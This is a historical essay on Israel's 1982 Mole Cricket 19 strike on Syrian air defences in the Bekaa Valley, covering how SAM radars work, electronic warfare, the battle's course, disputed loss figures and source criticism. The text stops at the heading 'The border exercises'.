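# Israel's 1982 attack on Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley: can preparation win a countermeasure contest?

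## Radar-guided missiles and the means of defeating them before 1982

On 9 June 1982, in the first week of its invasion of Lebanon, Israel attacked the Syrian air defences in the Bekaa Valley, a long plain in eastern Lebanon near the Syrian border. The targets were surface-to-air missile (SAM) batteries, units each with radars, launchers, missiles and a crew. The Israeli Air Force destroyed or silenced most of them in about two hours without losing any aircraft. The operation, codenamed Mole Cricket 19, was the first in which a Western-equipped air force broke up a Soviet-built missile network.

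Israel suffered badly against the same missiles in 1973 and spent the next nine years preparing. It is still debatable whether that preparation explains the result. Syrian mistakes may have mattered more, and the battle may have been only one stage in a contest that continued afterwards. The answer has some bearing on military AI, because an opponent can also study and deceive software that picks out targets in sensor data.

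### How a SAM battery works

A radar transmits radio energy and measures the echo from an aircraft. A missile battery depends on this at every step of an engagement. A search radar sweeps the sky and gives a rough position for anything in it. A tracking radar then points a narrow beam at one aircraft and follows it precisely enough for the crew to aim. After launch, the battery has to guide the missile to a target that is moving and probably turning, and in many systems the tracking radar does this too.

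The SA-6, the Soviet mobile system that made up most of the Syrian force in the Bekaa, carries its radars on a single tracked vehicle. Kopp (2009), in *NIIP 2K12 Kub/Kvadrat Self Propelled Air Defence System / SA-6 Gainful*, describes two radar turrets, one on top of the other. The lower turret searches for aircraft, and the upper one tracks the chosen aircraft and illuminates it by holding a continuous radio beam on it. Four other vehicles carry three missiles each.

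A receiver in the missile's nose picks up the illuminating beam as it bounces off the aircraft, and the missile steers towards that reflection. With this method, called semi-active homing, the missile needs no radar transmitter of its own to find the target. The receiver also compares the frequency of the reflection with that of the original beam. The difference, the Doppler shift, gives the closing speed between missile and aircraft, and a filter uses it to reject echoes from the ground. A fuse sets off the 57-kilogram warhead about 30 metres from the aircraft.

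An SA-6 battery can engage only one aircraft at a time, with two or three missiles. By Kopp's figures, the 1973 version takes 22 to 24 seconds to react, and its missile flies at about 600 metres a second. At the full range of 23 kilometres, the missile therefore flies for nearly 40 seconds. The engagement lasts about a minute, and the radar transmits for most of it.

The radar vehicle is the only part the battery cannot do without, because nothing else in the battery can illuminate a target. An outside search radar can do the lower turret's job, and Air Power Australia's *Surface to Air Missile Systems and Integrated Air Defence Systems* lists types that served the SA-6 in this way. An optical sight may let the crew follow an aircraft by eye, but without illumination the missile has no reflection to home on. A hit on the radar vehicle can thus leave four launchers and twelve missiles intact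 but useless until another radar arrives. Clary's *The Bekaa Valley* (1988), a US Air Force staff college case study based only on open sources, reports that Syrian crews in 1982 kept firing from sites that had lost their radars, and that the missiles were ineffective against manoeuvring aircraft.

### The defender's dilemma

A radar must transmit to guide a missile, and its transmissions reveal its position and frequency. An aircraft with a suitable receiver can usually detect a radar well before the radar can detect the aircraft. The radar's signal spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while that of the direct signal falls only with the square. Doubling the distance cuts the direct signal to a quarter of its strength and the echo to a sixteenth.

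Electronic intelligence is the collection and analysis of an opponent's radar signals. Aircraft or drones record the signals, preferably for months, and analysts work out where each radar stands, which frequencies it uses and how its crew behaves. Defenders usually respond with emission control, which means keeping radars off except when the crew needs them, so that the opponent cannot locate or study them. Moving the radars also helps, because the positions an opponent has recorded soon become useless. The SA-6 is well suited to this because it can set up or pack up in five minutes, but Kopp notes that armies in Middle Eastern wars often fired it from fixed earthworks. A battery that keeps its radar off has to rely on others for warning of a raid, and its crew gets less practice.

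An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal. The radar crew can defeat it by switching off in time, or by placing a decoy transmitter nearby to draw the missile away. Soviet designers provided for both in the 1973 version of the SA-6, which could interrupt its transmissions to evade the American Shrike missile. But a crew that switches off in the middle of an engagement also removes the radar reflection from the aircraft that its own missile is following, so an anti-radiation missile can save the aircraft even if it misses the radar.

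Jamming means transmitting signals that hide real radar echoes or drown out radio messages. It works best at long range, because the jammer's signal travels only one way while the radar's must travel out and back. As a jamming aircraft flies closer, its echo grows stronger relative to the noise until the radar can pick it out, at a distance called the burn-through range. Defenders respond by increasing their transmitting power, which lengthens the burn-through range, or by changing frequency, which forces the jammer to find them again or spread its power across more frequencies. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli Air Force in 1982, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) that jamming also has a drawback for the attacker, who cannot jam a signal and listen to it at the same time and so has to decide when to do each.

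Aircraft or rockets release chaff, a cloud of thin reflective strips that fills a radar screen with false echoes. The strips slow down almost at once and drift with the wind, so a radar that measures Doppler shift, as the SA-6's missile does, can tell them from a fast aircraft. A search radar that doesn't measure Doppler shift has more trouble distinguishing the two.

Decoys imitate a real target on a sensor so that the defender reacts to them. A small drone with an aircraft-sized echo can tempt a crew to break emission control by switching on its radar, and then to fire. An SA-6 battery has twelve missiles on its launchers and fires two or three at each target, so it can engage four to six targets before it has to reload. The usual countermeasure is firing discipline, in which the crew compares the track with reports from other sensors and holds fire until it is sure, but this is hard when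 the next echo may be a bomber.

The defender's countermeasures also conflict with each other. Increasing a radar's power to overcome jamming makes it easier to locate, and a battery that keeps its radar off to avoid anti-radiation missiles cannot check whether an approaching target is a decoy. An attacker can exploit these conflicts only by combining tools such as jamming, decoys and anti-radiation missiles.

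### What it means to win a round

Each of these moves belongs to a measure–countermeasure contest, in which each side repeatedly changes its equipment or tactics to defeat the other's latest change. A round of the contest begins when one side uses a new countermeasure and ends when the other has an effective answer. A side wins a round when it gets a result that the opponent cannot reverse before that result has served its purpose.

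By this definition, the outcome depends on how long the loser needs to find an effective response and how long the winner needs the advantage. Winning one round does not necessarily settle the contest, and it does not prove that the winner had better equipment.

The Six-Day War of June 1967 is an example of an effective countermeasure that came too late. Egypt, Jordan and Syria lost around 400 aircraft between them, many on the ground, and Israel defeated their armies within the week. Ivry, in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, writes that after the war the defeated air forces built more hardened shelters than they had aircraft, and added runways, so that Israel could not have repeated the result.

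The Arab states also turned to missiles. In the War of Attrition along the Suez Canal, which ended in August 1970, Israeli raids destroyed some Egyptian batteries but did not end the threat from them. Egypt then moved its missiles up to the canal, in breach of the ceasefire, and Israel held back because, in Ivry's account, it had no decisive way to defeat them. It had American electronic equipment from the Vietnam War and had worked out methods of attack, but it had not managed to develop a weapon for destroying the batteries.

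The air force suffered the consequences in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked together. Its plans had called for 48 hours to strike missile sites and air bases first, but it had to help contain two ground invasions from the first day. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the air force lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties over three days, a rate of 4.1 per cent. At that rate, an aircraft had a 43 per cent chance of surviving 20 sorties. In a hurried raid on the Syrian batteries on 7 October, Israel lost six Phantoms and destroyed only one battery, because the others had moved since it last located them. Missiles and guns hit 53 of Israel's 170 A-4 Skyhawks and 33 of its 177 F-4 Phantoms. Guns and shoulder-fired missiles did much of this damage. Kopp says the usual figure for losses to the radar-guided SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 systems is around 40 aircraft, though this is still disputed,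 and rates the SA-6 as the most effective of the three. Israel won the war on the ground, but its airmen took little comfort from that. Ezer Weizman, a former commander of the air force, summed up the mood by saying that "the missile bent the wing of the fighter plane", as Ivry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century*.

### Syria moves its missiles into the Bekaa

After Israel made peace with Egypt in 1979, the main missile threat to its aircraft was in the north. Syria had kept troops in Lebanon since 1976, during the civil war there, and Israeli aircraft flew over the country almost freely. Syrian fighters had tried to interfere but lost so often that they mostly stayed on their own side of the border. On 28 April 1981 Israeli aircraft shot down two Syrian helicopters in Lebanon, where Syrian forces were fighting Christian militias allied with Israel. The next day Syria moved SA-6 batteries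 into the Bekaa Valley.

Syria called the missiles defensive. Ivry similarly explains that the Syrians knew they could not match Israel in air combat and used missiles for protection instead. Time's *The U.S. seeks a solution to the missile confrontation in Lebanon*, a report from May 1981, adds a political motive. President Hafez Assad had isolated himself among Arab governments by backing Iran in its war with Iraq, and he stood to gain from defying Israel. The missiles stood uncamouflaged in plain view beside the Beirut–Damascus highway, which suits a political display better than an ambush. Syria may well have had both motives. One Israeli official admitted to the magazine that Israel had expected Syria to deploy the missiles once Israel attacked the helicopters.

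Israel objected that the deployment broke a tacit understanding reached in 1976. Simcha Dinitz, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, told Time that he had helped negotiate its "red line" terms with the United States and that they barred Syrian missiles from Lebanon. Syria had taken no part in those talks and had never agreed to the terms. Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied that any red line existed.

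The military complaint was more solid, though some people overstated it. The missiles did threaten Israeli aircraft over Lebanon, both on reconnaissance flights and in support of any ground operation. A newspaper report of the time, *Begin threatens to bomb Syrian missiles*, cited a reference book that gave the SA-6 a possible range of 60 kilometres, which might just have reached high-flying aircraft over the northern tip of Israel. By Kopp's figure of 25 kilometres at most, batteries near Zahle, in the middle of the valley, could not have reached them. Western experts questioned in Time why the missiles troubled Israel so much, since in 1973 the United States had rushed it electronic "black boxes" that confounded the SA-6. But jamming a battery doesn't destroy it, so every later flight faces the risk again.

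Israel nearly attacked at once. Begin told the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, on 11 May that the air force had planned three raids for 30 April, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin tells US 'get Syria's SAM missiles our or else'* reports that only bad weather stopped them. According to JTA's *Begin Discloses He Ordered Air Strike II Days Ago Against Syrian Missiles*, Secretary of State Alexander Haig asked for time the day after Begin gave the order. President Ronald Reagan then sent a letter and asked what danger there was in waiting. Begin replied that Israeli pilots might be killed or captured, and that Israel was accepting this risk by agreeing to further delay. The American envoy Philip Habib tried to negotiate the removal of the missiles but failed.

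Ivry gave Air & Space Forces Magazine two other reasons against a strike that year. The peace treaty with Egypt required Israel to complete its withdrawal from the Sinai in 1982, and a clash with Syria could have upset that. The air force was also preparing to bomb the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, which it did on 7 June 1981.

By then Begin had told the Knesset that there were 14 batteries in Lebanon and along the border: five SA-6 batteries inside Lebanon; four SA-6, two SA-2 and two SA-3 batteries on the border; and one SA-9 battery with a Libyan crew. Opposition members protested at once that he was revealing too much. From that day Syria knew that Israel had found its batteries and was prepared to bomb them if diplomacy failed. It left SA-6 batteries dug in for more than a year, while Israeli drones flew overhead and recorded their signals.

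## The attack of 9 June 1982, step by step

Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 to drive the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) out of range of its northern towns. It urged Syria to stay out, but by the next day Israeli and Syrian troops were clashing in the east. Ivry recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Northern Command, the headquarters running the ground war, wanted the air force to attack the missiles on Tuesday 8 June. He, Defence Minister Ariel Sharon and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, decided to wait. Northern Command thought its troops could reach the Beirut–Damascus road on Tuesday without the attack, and attacking Syrian crews might have widened the war.

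Ivry had his own reason to ask for another 24 hours, because he had learned that Syria was about to rearrange its air defences and he wanted to see the result before attacking. He still kept almost 100 aircraft, mostly F-4 Phantoms, armed for Tuesday in case the fighting forced him to attack that day.

During the night Syria moved SA-6 batteries into Lebanon from the Golan Heights, the plateau between Damascus and northern Israel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Israeli drones spotted five of them, and Israel raised the number of sites in its attack plan from 14 to 19. An attack on Tuesday would have met five batteries nobody had planned for. Israel had made the opposite mistake in October 1973, when its Phantoms attacked positions that the Syrian batteries had already left.

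Ivry also inferred from the move that Syria did not expect a general war, because otherwise it would not have thinned out the Golan batteries, which guarded the approach to Damascus. An attack confined to Lebanon now looked less dangerous. By Tuesday night the army had still not reached its objectives, and the commanders agreed to ask the government for permission to attack.

### The last hours before the attack

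The cabinet met on Wednesday morning. Sharon brought Amos Amir, a brigadier general who had just left a senior air force post, to answer technical questions. The planners expected approval by 10:00 and an attack at noon, but the meeting ran long, and Ivry moved the start to 14:00 so that his crews would not have to rush. In *Airpower in 20th Century*, Ivry puts the decision after 11:00, while Air & Space Forces Magazine, which interviewed him, puts it shortly after 10:00. The discrepancy does not affect the start time, which he had already changed. JTA reported that day that Philip Habib, the American envoy, had arrived in Damascus only hours before the attack, reportedly with Israel's conditions for ending the fighting.

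Ivry divided the command. Colonel Aviem Sela and Itzik Ben Israel ran the attack on the missiles from a room one floor below the main command centre, with a team that had rehearsed it many times. Ivry stayed upstairs and took charge of the air combat because he thought the Syrian fighters were the most likely source of surprises. The missile team did not know about the air battle while it was happening.

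Until 14:00 several Syrian aircraft were patrolling their own side of the border. When the attack began, Syrian commanders ordered all of them to turn east and land, and Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that within five minutes none were in the air. The order made sense because, with no Syrian aircraft up, missile crews could fire at anything that flew without first identifying it. Ivry thought the Syrians were counting on their missiles to succeed as they had in 1973.

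The order also removed one of the few reasons Syrian crews had to hesitate. After 14:00 they no longer needed to check whether each echo came from their own side before they fired, and some of those checks might also have exposed a decoy.

### Decoys draw the missiles

Clary gives the fullest account of what happened next and divides the attack into deception, suppression and destruction. Neither he nor Ivry quotes anyone from a Syrian missile crew, so a crew's view of the battle has to be inferred from how the SA-6 worked.

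Small propeller-driven drones flew over the valley first, probably a mix of two Israeli types. The Mastiff carried a stabilised television camera and a panoramic camera, and the Scout carried receivers that picked up radar signals. Both sent their data straight to command posts on the ground and in the air. They were there to confirm each battery's position and frequencies, and to prompt the crews into switching on their radars. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his one squadron of these drones was too small, but could keep at least two in the air at all times. On the morning of the attack, the squadron was following every battery.

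The Syrian crews had seen such drones overhead for a year, and Clary thinks they probably paid no more attention to them than usual. They reacted very differently to the decoys, which looked and moved much more like attacking jets on a radar screen. Israeli aircraft launched one type, the Samson, and Israeli crews on the ground launched another, the Delilah.

A crew would have seen many fast echoes approaching. At 900 kilometres an hour, a jet covers the SA-6's full range in about a minute and a half, and a single engagement could take a minute of that, leaving little time to see whether the echoes behaved like bombers. If the crew fired, it would at least be doing its job. Leaving its radar off would have saved its missiles but let real bombers through unopposed. Tracking the echoes without firing carried nearly the same risk and also gave away the crew's position and radar frequency.

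Most crews fired, and Clary writes that they launched most of their available missiles at the decoys. A battery had twelve missiles, enough for only four to six targets, so a crew that fired without a break would have emptied its launchers in about four to six minutes.

Clary adds that the decoys came in with the afternoon sun directly behind them, dazzling the optical sights and forcing the crews to rely on radar. This is doubtful, because at 14:00 in June the sun over Lebanon is still more than 50 degrees above the horizon, much too high to be directly behind a distant drone. Glare may have helped a little, particularly later in the afternoon, but an SA-6 crew needs its radar to guide a missile in any light.

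Many accounts say Syrian crews fired 57 missiles, and some say they fired all of them at drones. The usual source is the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's book on American air power, published in 2000. Ivry gives no number, and Clary's account does not fit with 57. He counts 19 SA-6 batteries, which would have had 228 missiles ready to fire, so 57 would be only a quarter of them, not "most". The figure is also exactly three missiles per battery, so someone may have calculated it from a standard salvo instead of counting launches. It is unconfirmed without a Syrian or Israeli record to support it.

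### Jamming, artillery and anti-radiation missiles

An Israeli Boeing 707 full of electronic equipment had been listening all this time. In Clary's account, its receivers showed when the Syrian radars were fully active and when the batteries had begun to reload, and the suppression phase started then. The 707 could not listen and jam at once, so it listened while the Syrian crews were giving away information and switched to jamming once the strike aircraft needed protection.

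Other jammers operated from the ground, CH-53 helicopters and the attacking aircraft. Rockets scattered chaff over the valley, about twice as much as the air force's analysts had calculated it would need, according to Ivry. Howitzers shelled the sites, and Ze'ev rockets attacked them with guided cluster munitions. The gunners corrected their aim using television pictures from the Mastiffs. The Phantoms then fired American-made Shrike and Standard anti-radiation missiles at the radars.

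A Syrian crew would have watched its screen fill with noise and false echoes when its launchers were empty or nearly empty. Shells were landing around the men who had to load new missiles in the open. The crew could try to get through the jamming only by transmitting, with anti-radiation missiles on the way. If it switched off its radar, it could no longer guide its own missiles, and it was still exposed to artillery because the Israeli gunners were aiming with a camera and did not need a radar signal.

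The remaining option was to leave, but an SA-6 battery needs five minutes to pack up, which is a long time under shellfire with drones watching. By then, even a crew that made no mistakes had no good choice left. It had better choices before it fired at the decoys, or in the earlier weeks when it could have moved without being shelled.

The Phantoms ran less risk than in 1973. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts their launch distance at nearly 22 miles (about 35 kilometres), well beyond the reach of an SA-6. The site is a weak source, because it also wrongly claims that anti-radiation missiles home on heat. Ivry was more cautious. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missiles flew fast and gave the Phantoms just enough distance to get away, and that the air force left its laser-guided bombs for later because they were too slow for this stage.

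### Bombers finish off the sites

After the missile strike, the commander used the drones' pictures and the 707's receivers to work out which batteries were still active. According to Clary, F-16s, A-4s and Israeli-built Kfirs carried out the destruction phase. They flew in low and attacked the launchers and surviving radar vehicles at each site from several directions at once, using cluster bombs, ordinary bombs and some weapons they could release from a distance.

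Crews that had lost their radar could see the aircraft only by eye. Some kept firing, without effect. Others lit smoke to hide their sites from laser-guided weapons, which Israel was not yet using. They lit it too late to hide anything, and it showed the pilots where to aim. Hurley (1989), in the *Winter Fireside Readings* issue of the US Air Force's *Airpower Journal*, makes the same point about the smoke. The last working crews then switched off their radars.

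Shutting down the radars, the final step, had some use, although Clary calls it futile. A radar that no longer transmits is safe from anti-radiation missiles, and its crew might hope to fight again after dark or from another position. Shutting down could not save a site that a drone was already filming, but it did make the Israelis less certain about what they had destroyed.

### The air battle

The missile crews asked for help within 20 minutes of the first strike. Syrian commanders reversed their earlier order and sent up MiG-21 and MiG-23 fighters to disrupt the attack. By Ivry's account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, the formations entered the valley every three to five minutes along the same route, so he could choose where to ambush them.

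Syrian pilots depended on ground controllers, who watched the radar and told them by radio where to fly and whom to attack. Israeli strikes on the valley destroyed radars that the controllers needed, and Israeli jamming drowned out the controllers' voices. The Syrian fighters also flew fairly low to look for the attacking aircraft, and at that height the radars inside Syria could not see them well enough to guide them. Clary quotes a witness on the ground who saw a group of Syrian fighters flying figures of eight, apparently with no idea what to do next.

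The Israeli pilots could still talk to their controllers. Clary credits radios that hopped rapidly between frequencies, which the Syrians could not jam. He describes drones circling over Syrian airfields, letting Israeli commanders watch the MiGs take off on television. The MiGs carried receivers that warned the pilot of a radar-guided missile from ahead or behind but not from the side, so the Israelis approached from the side. The Israelis' newer missiles could hit a target from any direction, while the Syrians had to get behind an aircraft to shoot at it.

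Ivry's main worry was that his pilots would hit each other. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that more than 100 aircraft were sometimes flying over an area of about 1,500 square miles. So he let in only one formation of four fighters at a time, for a fight of one or two minutes, even if some MiGs escaped. He refused to let controllers order an attack on an unidentified aircraft, and he called his pilots back before they could chase anyone into Syria. In *Airpower in 20th Century* he adds that he drew some of the fights over Israeli ground troops so that they could capture Syrian airmen who ejected. They caught nine, whom he wanted for an exchange if Israel lost any crews.

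Jamming was only one reason for the result. The Syrian fighters took off late, with older missiles and little warning, and flew into a fight that Ivry was already controlling. Better radio contact would have told the pilots more about their situation but would not have changed most of it. Ivry believed the Syrian pilots were close to panic, but he was in a command post in Tel Aviv, judging by how they flew and what he heard.

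### Ivry stops the attack

During the air battle, Sela came upstairs and whispered a report to Ivry. By Ivry's account in *Airpower in 20th Century*, 13 batteries were destroyed, with two separate confirmations for each. The other six were "paralysed", with one confirmation each, and no radar in the valley was still transmitting.

Armed aircraft were still circling, ready to go back for the six. Ivry called off the attack at once and sent the aircraft to help the army elsewhere in Lebanon. He did not consult Eitan, who was sitting beside him. He thought more strikes would add little, and that with so many aircraft in so little space, the greatest danger was now that the Israelis would shoot down one of their own. Some of the waiting pilots never got a target and had to drop their bombs into the sea before landing. Ivry heard criticism of the decision that evening, though he says everyone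 later supported it. He also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, with the aircraft so crowded together, it was "mainly luck" that he had lost none.

His decision rested partly on the silence of the radars, but a radar could be silent because it was wrecked or because its crew had switched it off, as Clary says the last Syrian crews did. The air force had demanded two confirmations because smoke or a bad viewing angle could make a damaged site look destroyed. Some of the six batteries with only one confirmation may therefore have been able to fire again. Later histories report that Israeli aircraft returned the next day and destroyed two batteries left over from the first attack and four that Syria had brought in overnight.

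Whether a battery was wrecked or silent made little difference to the ground war that afternoon, because neither could stop Israeli aircraft from flying.

### How many batteries did Israel destroy?

The published counts of batteries disagree, mainly because their authors count different things.

| Source | Batteries | Time | How the count was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 16 to 19 sites disabled | Not given | American officers, from published and intelligence reports and interviews |
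| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed | About 10 minutes | Published sources only |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | All 19 destroyed | Within 2 hours | Interviews with Ivry |
| *Airpower in 20th Century* | 13 destroyed, 6 paralysed | Before Ivry ended the attack | Sela's report to Ivry during the battle |
| Figure in general reference works | 29 of 30 destroyed | By the end of the day | Unclear |

*The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (Clarke, 1983) reports a study of the invasion, made within a year of it, by a group of American officers whom Clarke led at the National War College. Their range of 16 to 19 is less precise than the later figures, but it reflects what outsiders could find out. The officers wrote that strained relations between Washington and Jerusalem had kept Israel from sharing everything it knew.

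Ivry's figures are the most useful because they show how sure the air force was of each result. They also explain the magazine's total of 19, which is the sum of his 13 and 6. Ivry was the magazine's source, so its total does not independently confirm his count. Clary took his figure of 17 from a 1984 study of the battle that Lambeth wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. That figure fits well with the reports that two batteries survived until the next day.

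The figure of 29 is harder to explain and has no visible support as a count for the afternoon of 9 June. Ivry's 19 batteries already included the ones that had just arrived from the Golan, although he writes of "over 19". The higher number may also cover batteries inside Syria or ones Israel destroyed later. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that about two weeks after the battle the air force probably hit three of a new group of four. A 1986 headline in a military magazine put the score between the air force and the missiles at "28:0", which also looks like a total for the whole war.

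Clary's figure of ten minutes and the magazine's figure of two hours can both be right. A concentrated strike could have put most of the batteries out of action in ten minutes, with aircraft then returning to check and destroy what was left. Ivry's account of the Syrian fighters supports this, because in it the missile crews were already desperate for help after 20 minutes. Clary is probably wrong to describe all 19 sites as SA-6 batteries. Ivry remembers a mixture of SA-6s and the older SA-2s and SA-3s, and Begin had listed all three types in 1981.

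### Aircraft losses on both sides

Many accounts don't separate the first day's air battle from the fighting that followed, which lasted until a ceasefire at noon on 11 June.

| Source | Syrian aircraft shot down on 9 June | Syrian aircraft shot down in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| JTA | At least 20, according to Sharon that evening | Not given |
| Clary | 23 | 85 |
| Clarke | Not given | 85 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | About 26 in half an hour | 82 by noon on 11 June |
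| *Airpower in 20th Century* | 26 in 40 minutes, according to Ivry | About 90 in three days of air combat, plus 9 shot down from the ground, according to another chapter |

Other accounts give a figure of 29 for the first day. The counts differ little for an air battle, in which two pilots may claim the same aircraft and a damaged one may get home. They all come from the Israeli side or from writers who relied on it, so their agreement is weak evidence for the exact number. They still support a best available estimate of more than 20 Syrian aircraft lost on the first day and more than 80 in three days.

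The two sides disagreed completely about Israeli losses. JTA reported on the evening of the battle that Damascus claimed to have shot down 35 Israeli aircraft, while Sharon claimed that all Israeli aircraft had returned. Krasnaya Zvezda, the Soviet military's newspaper, later put Israeli losses in the fighting at 67 and printed an interview with a Syrian pilot who described shooting down an F-15. Many Soviet officers did not believe it. If Israel had lost even half of the 35, Syria would have had wreckage and prisoners to show, and the Israeli air force could hardly have kept flying over Lebanon as freely as it did for the rest of the week.

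Israel lost no aircraft to the missiles or the MiGs on 9 June, but it did lose aircraft at other times in the war. The same JTA report mentions an Israeli pilot shot down and captured before the battle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a missile bringing down a Phantom about two weeks after it. Loss totals usually leave out drones, and the Syrians shot down at least one.

### Where the details come from

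Ivry made the decisions about the delay, the new start time, the handling of the fighters and the order to stop, and he is the main source for them. But he wrote his chapter almost three decades later, about the greatest success of his career, and the small disagreement over the time of the cabinet's approval shows that his memory for detail was not perfect. His explanations of what the Syrians were thinking are guesses.

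Most of the tactical detail comes from the trade press. Clary and Hurley relied heavily on electronics and arms industry magazines from 1982 and 1983, especially for the drones, the jammers and the aircraft that carried them. Those magazines had good contacts, but manufacturers wanted to sell their equipment and Israel wanted to protect its secrets. Ivry admits that the air force deliberately publicised the E-2C, an American radar aircraft that Clary places at the centre of the battle, as cover for other activities. Clary's account of its role is therefore open to some doubt, although Ivry also confirmed to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft sent its radar picture to his command post.

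Clary writes "probably" where he is inferring which drones flew first and how little attention the Syrians paid to them. Accounts differ on what made the crews switch on their radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions only the drones that went in first. Clary writes that these drones helped, but that the Samsons and Delilahs got the crews' full attention. His version is more convincing, since a slow drone that crews had watched for a year would imitate a jet poorly.

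The weapons are even less certain. Clary and Air & Space Forces Magazine both describe Phantoms firing anti-radiation missiles. The National Interest's *How Israeli F-15s and F-16s Decimated the Syrian Air Force* adds the Keres, an anti-radiation missile that Israeli crews fired from trucks. Weapons and Warfare describes 24 Phantoms, each carrying two missiles that it calls "Purple Fists". These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because the Keres was an Israeli version of the Standard missile that Clary names, and Clarke's group concluded in 1983 that Israel fired such missiles from both the ground and the air. Nobody has published how many radars each weapon hit, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from anti-radiation missiles and how much from artillery or bombs.

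The records that could settle this are still secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* noted 34 years after the battle that the details were still classified. In 2021 the CIA released the American intelligence agencies' assessment, *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), with nearly all of the pages on air and air-defence operations blacked out. One judgement still readable is that the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons for the defeat, not the way they had used them.

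## The case that preparation won the battle

Ivry credits the victory to nine years of work by his own side. Within months of the 1973 war, the air force set out to beat the missiles, and if he is right, by June 1982 it had left missile crews almost no way to save themselves. He remembers that the command post, after the cabinet approved the attack, felt like the minutes before a school-leaving exam. Everyone had studied the material for years and worried only about unexpected questions.

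### A system instead of a weapon

The air force summed up the lessons of the war in a document dated 30 January 1974, about three months after the fighting ended, and its commander, Benny Peled, approved it. The chapter on weapons called for a "surface-to-air missile operation system", and Ivry stresses the word "system". Better missiles or jammers would not be enough without intelligence, command, communications and training that worked together with them. For example, a pilot with a precise bomb still needed the correct position of the target.

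That had been a problem in 1973. Before the war Peled had asked Major Ezra Harel to investigate the air force's computer system. Harel told The Jerusalem Post that soldiers filed reports that never reached their destination, and that the war broke out before he could finish fixing this. In the same article, Eliahu Yitzhaki, who later ran the air force's electronic warfare, describes two operations from the last days of the war. On 17 October four aircraft attacked Egyptian batteries by flying in low, climbing and then diving away, and the Egyptians hit all four. For the next operation, the planners worked closely with the electronic warfare division, the aircraft flew high, and all came back undamaged. Yitzhaki was not neutral about the value of electronic warfare, and two raids prove little. Still, the air force had some reason to believe in a combined system before it wrote the January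 document.

Amos Amir, head of operations when the rebuilding began, planned a command centre where a computer would collect every report on the batteries and show where they were now, "not where they were 10 hours ago". Sela, who ran the missile attack, says in Weapons and Warfare that scientists from the Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre, helped build a program that could match hundreds of aircraft and weapons to dozens of batteries and radars during a battle. Its main programmer, Menachem Kraus, who had no formal education, sat in the command post in civilian clothes on 9 June.

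Finkel (2019), in *Force Design for Operation "Mole Cricket 19" (1973-1982)*, attributes the success to quick, flexible experiments and purchasing, and to the patience to keep going for almost a decade. Some of the technology, such as digital computers small enough for an aircraft, was barely ready when the work began.

*Airpower in 20th Century* reports that after 1973 the ground forces came first for budgets and manpower, so the air force had to be patient and work with less money than it was used to. Colonel Eli Cohen of the air force's planning staff wrote in a 1982 summary, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that it had dealt with almost all the failures of 1973, and had left the rest because it lacked resources or had more vital things to do. For example, it never got a separate wing for its transport aircraft. *Revolution in military affairs* (2022) describes the operation as a limited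 kind of revolution that suits small countries, in which a force concentrates on solving one military problem.

Clarke and his colleagues date the attack plan to the late 1970s, before Syria had any missiles in the Bekaa. The plan was meant for any heavy concentration of missiles. Ivry likewise explains that the air force could combine the parts of its system differently for different places. The combination for Lebanon was one variant, although it became the focus of training.

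Ewig (1984), in *Surprise from Zion*, argues that the Syrians had seen or heard of most of the Israeli equipment and munitions, and were surprised by how Israel used them. This supports the thinking behind the 1974 requirement. A defender who has seen a new missile can look for a way to counter it, but will find it much harder to prepare for a combination that nobody has yet used in full.

### How each preparation narrowed the crews' choices

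A crew under jamming can change frequency, but Israel had spent months finding out which frequencies the Syrian radars used. *Eighty to nil* (Stephens, 2018) describes drones flying into the valley to make Syrian crews switch on their radars. Israel recorded the signals and used them to plot the batteries and build a library from which its engineers could design jamming in advance. It also had photographs from reconnaissance aircraft and American satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh, reports that clandestine operations in May 1982 added data on frequencies and radar coverage. A library like this holds only signals that crews have transmitted, so it would have missed any frequency that Syria had saved for wartime.

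A crew can also move its battery. Israel had attacked empty positions in 1973, but by 1982 it had drones to follow the batteries from hour to hour. Ivry would not attack that morning unless he knew where every battery was. His drones were less useful at night, so Syrian crews could still move after dark. But they also had to keep their batteries hidden after sunrise, and the crews of the five batteries from the Golan failed to do so.

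Switching off the radar gives some protection from anti-radiation missiles, but none from a bomb guided by camera. Avi Barber, who commanded a Phantom squadron in the attack, told The Jerusalem Post that each of his aircraft carried two one-ton electro-optical bombs, which the navigator could steer after release, and that he had identified his own target from 32 kilometres away. Stephens also writes that the Phantoms used television-guided bombs, from 30 kilometres, whereas Clary and Air & Space Forces Magazine report that they fired anti-radiation missiles. They may well have used both. If Barber is right, a crew that switched off its radar in time to save it from a missile could still lose it to a guided bomb, provided that Israel already knew where the battery was.

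Rehearsal mattered because the attack depended on timing. The decoys gave Israel an opening that would last only until the Syrian missile crews had reloaded, and any delay between stages would have given them time to recover. According to Clary, pilots practised for more than a year against simulated SA-6 sites in the Negev desert in southern Israel. They also practised jamming the radio links between fighters and ground controllers. The command post team rehearsed many times, sometimes with aircraft flying and sometimes only in simulation. This trained the Israelis to keep to their schedule, but they could not rehearse against a Syrian crew that adapted, because a dummy site cannot change frequency or hold its fire.

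### The border exercises

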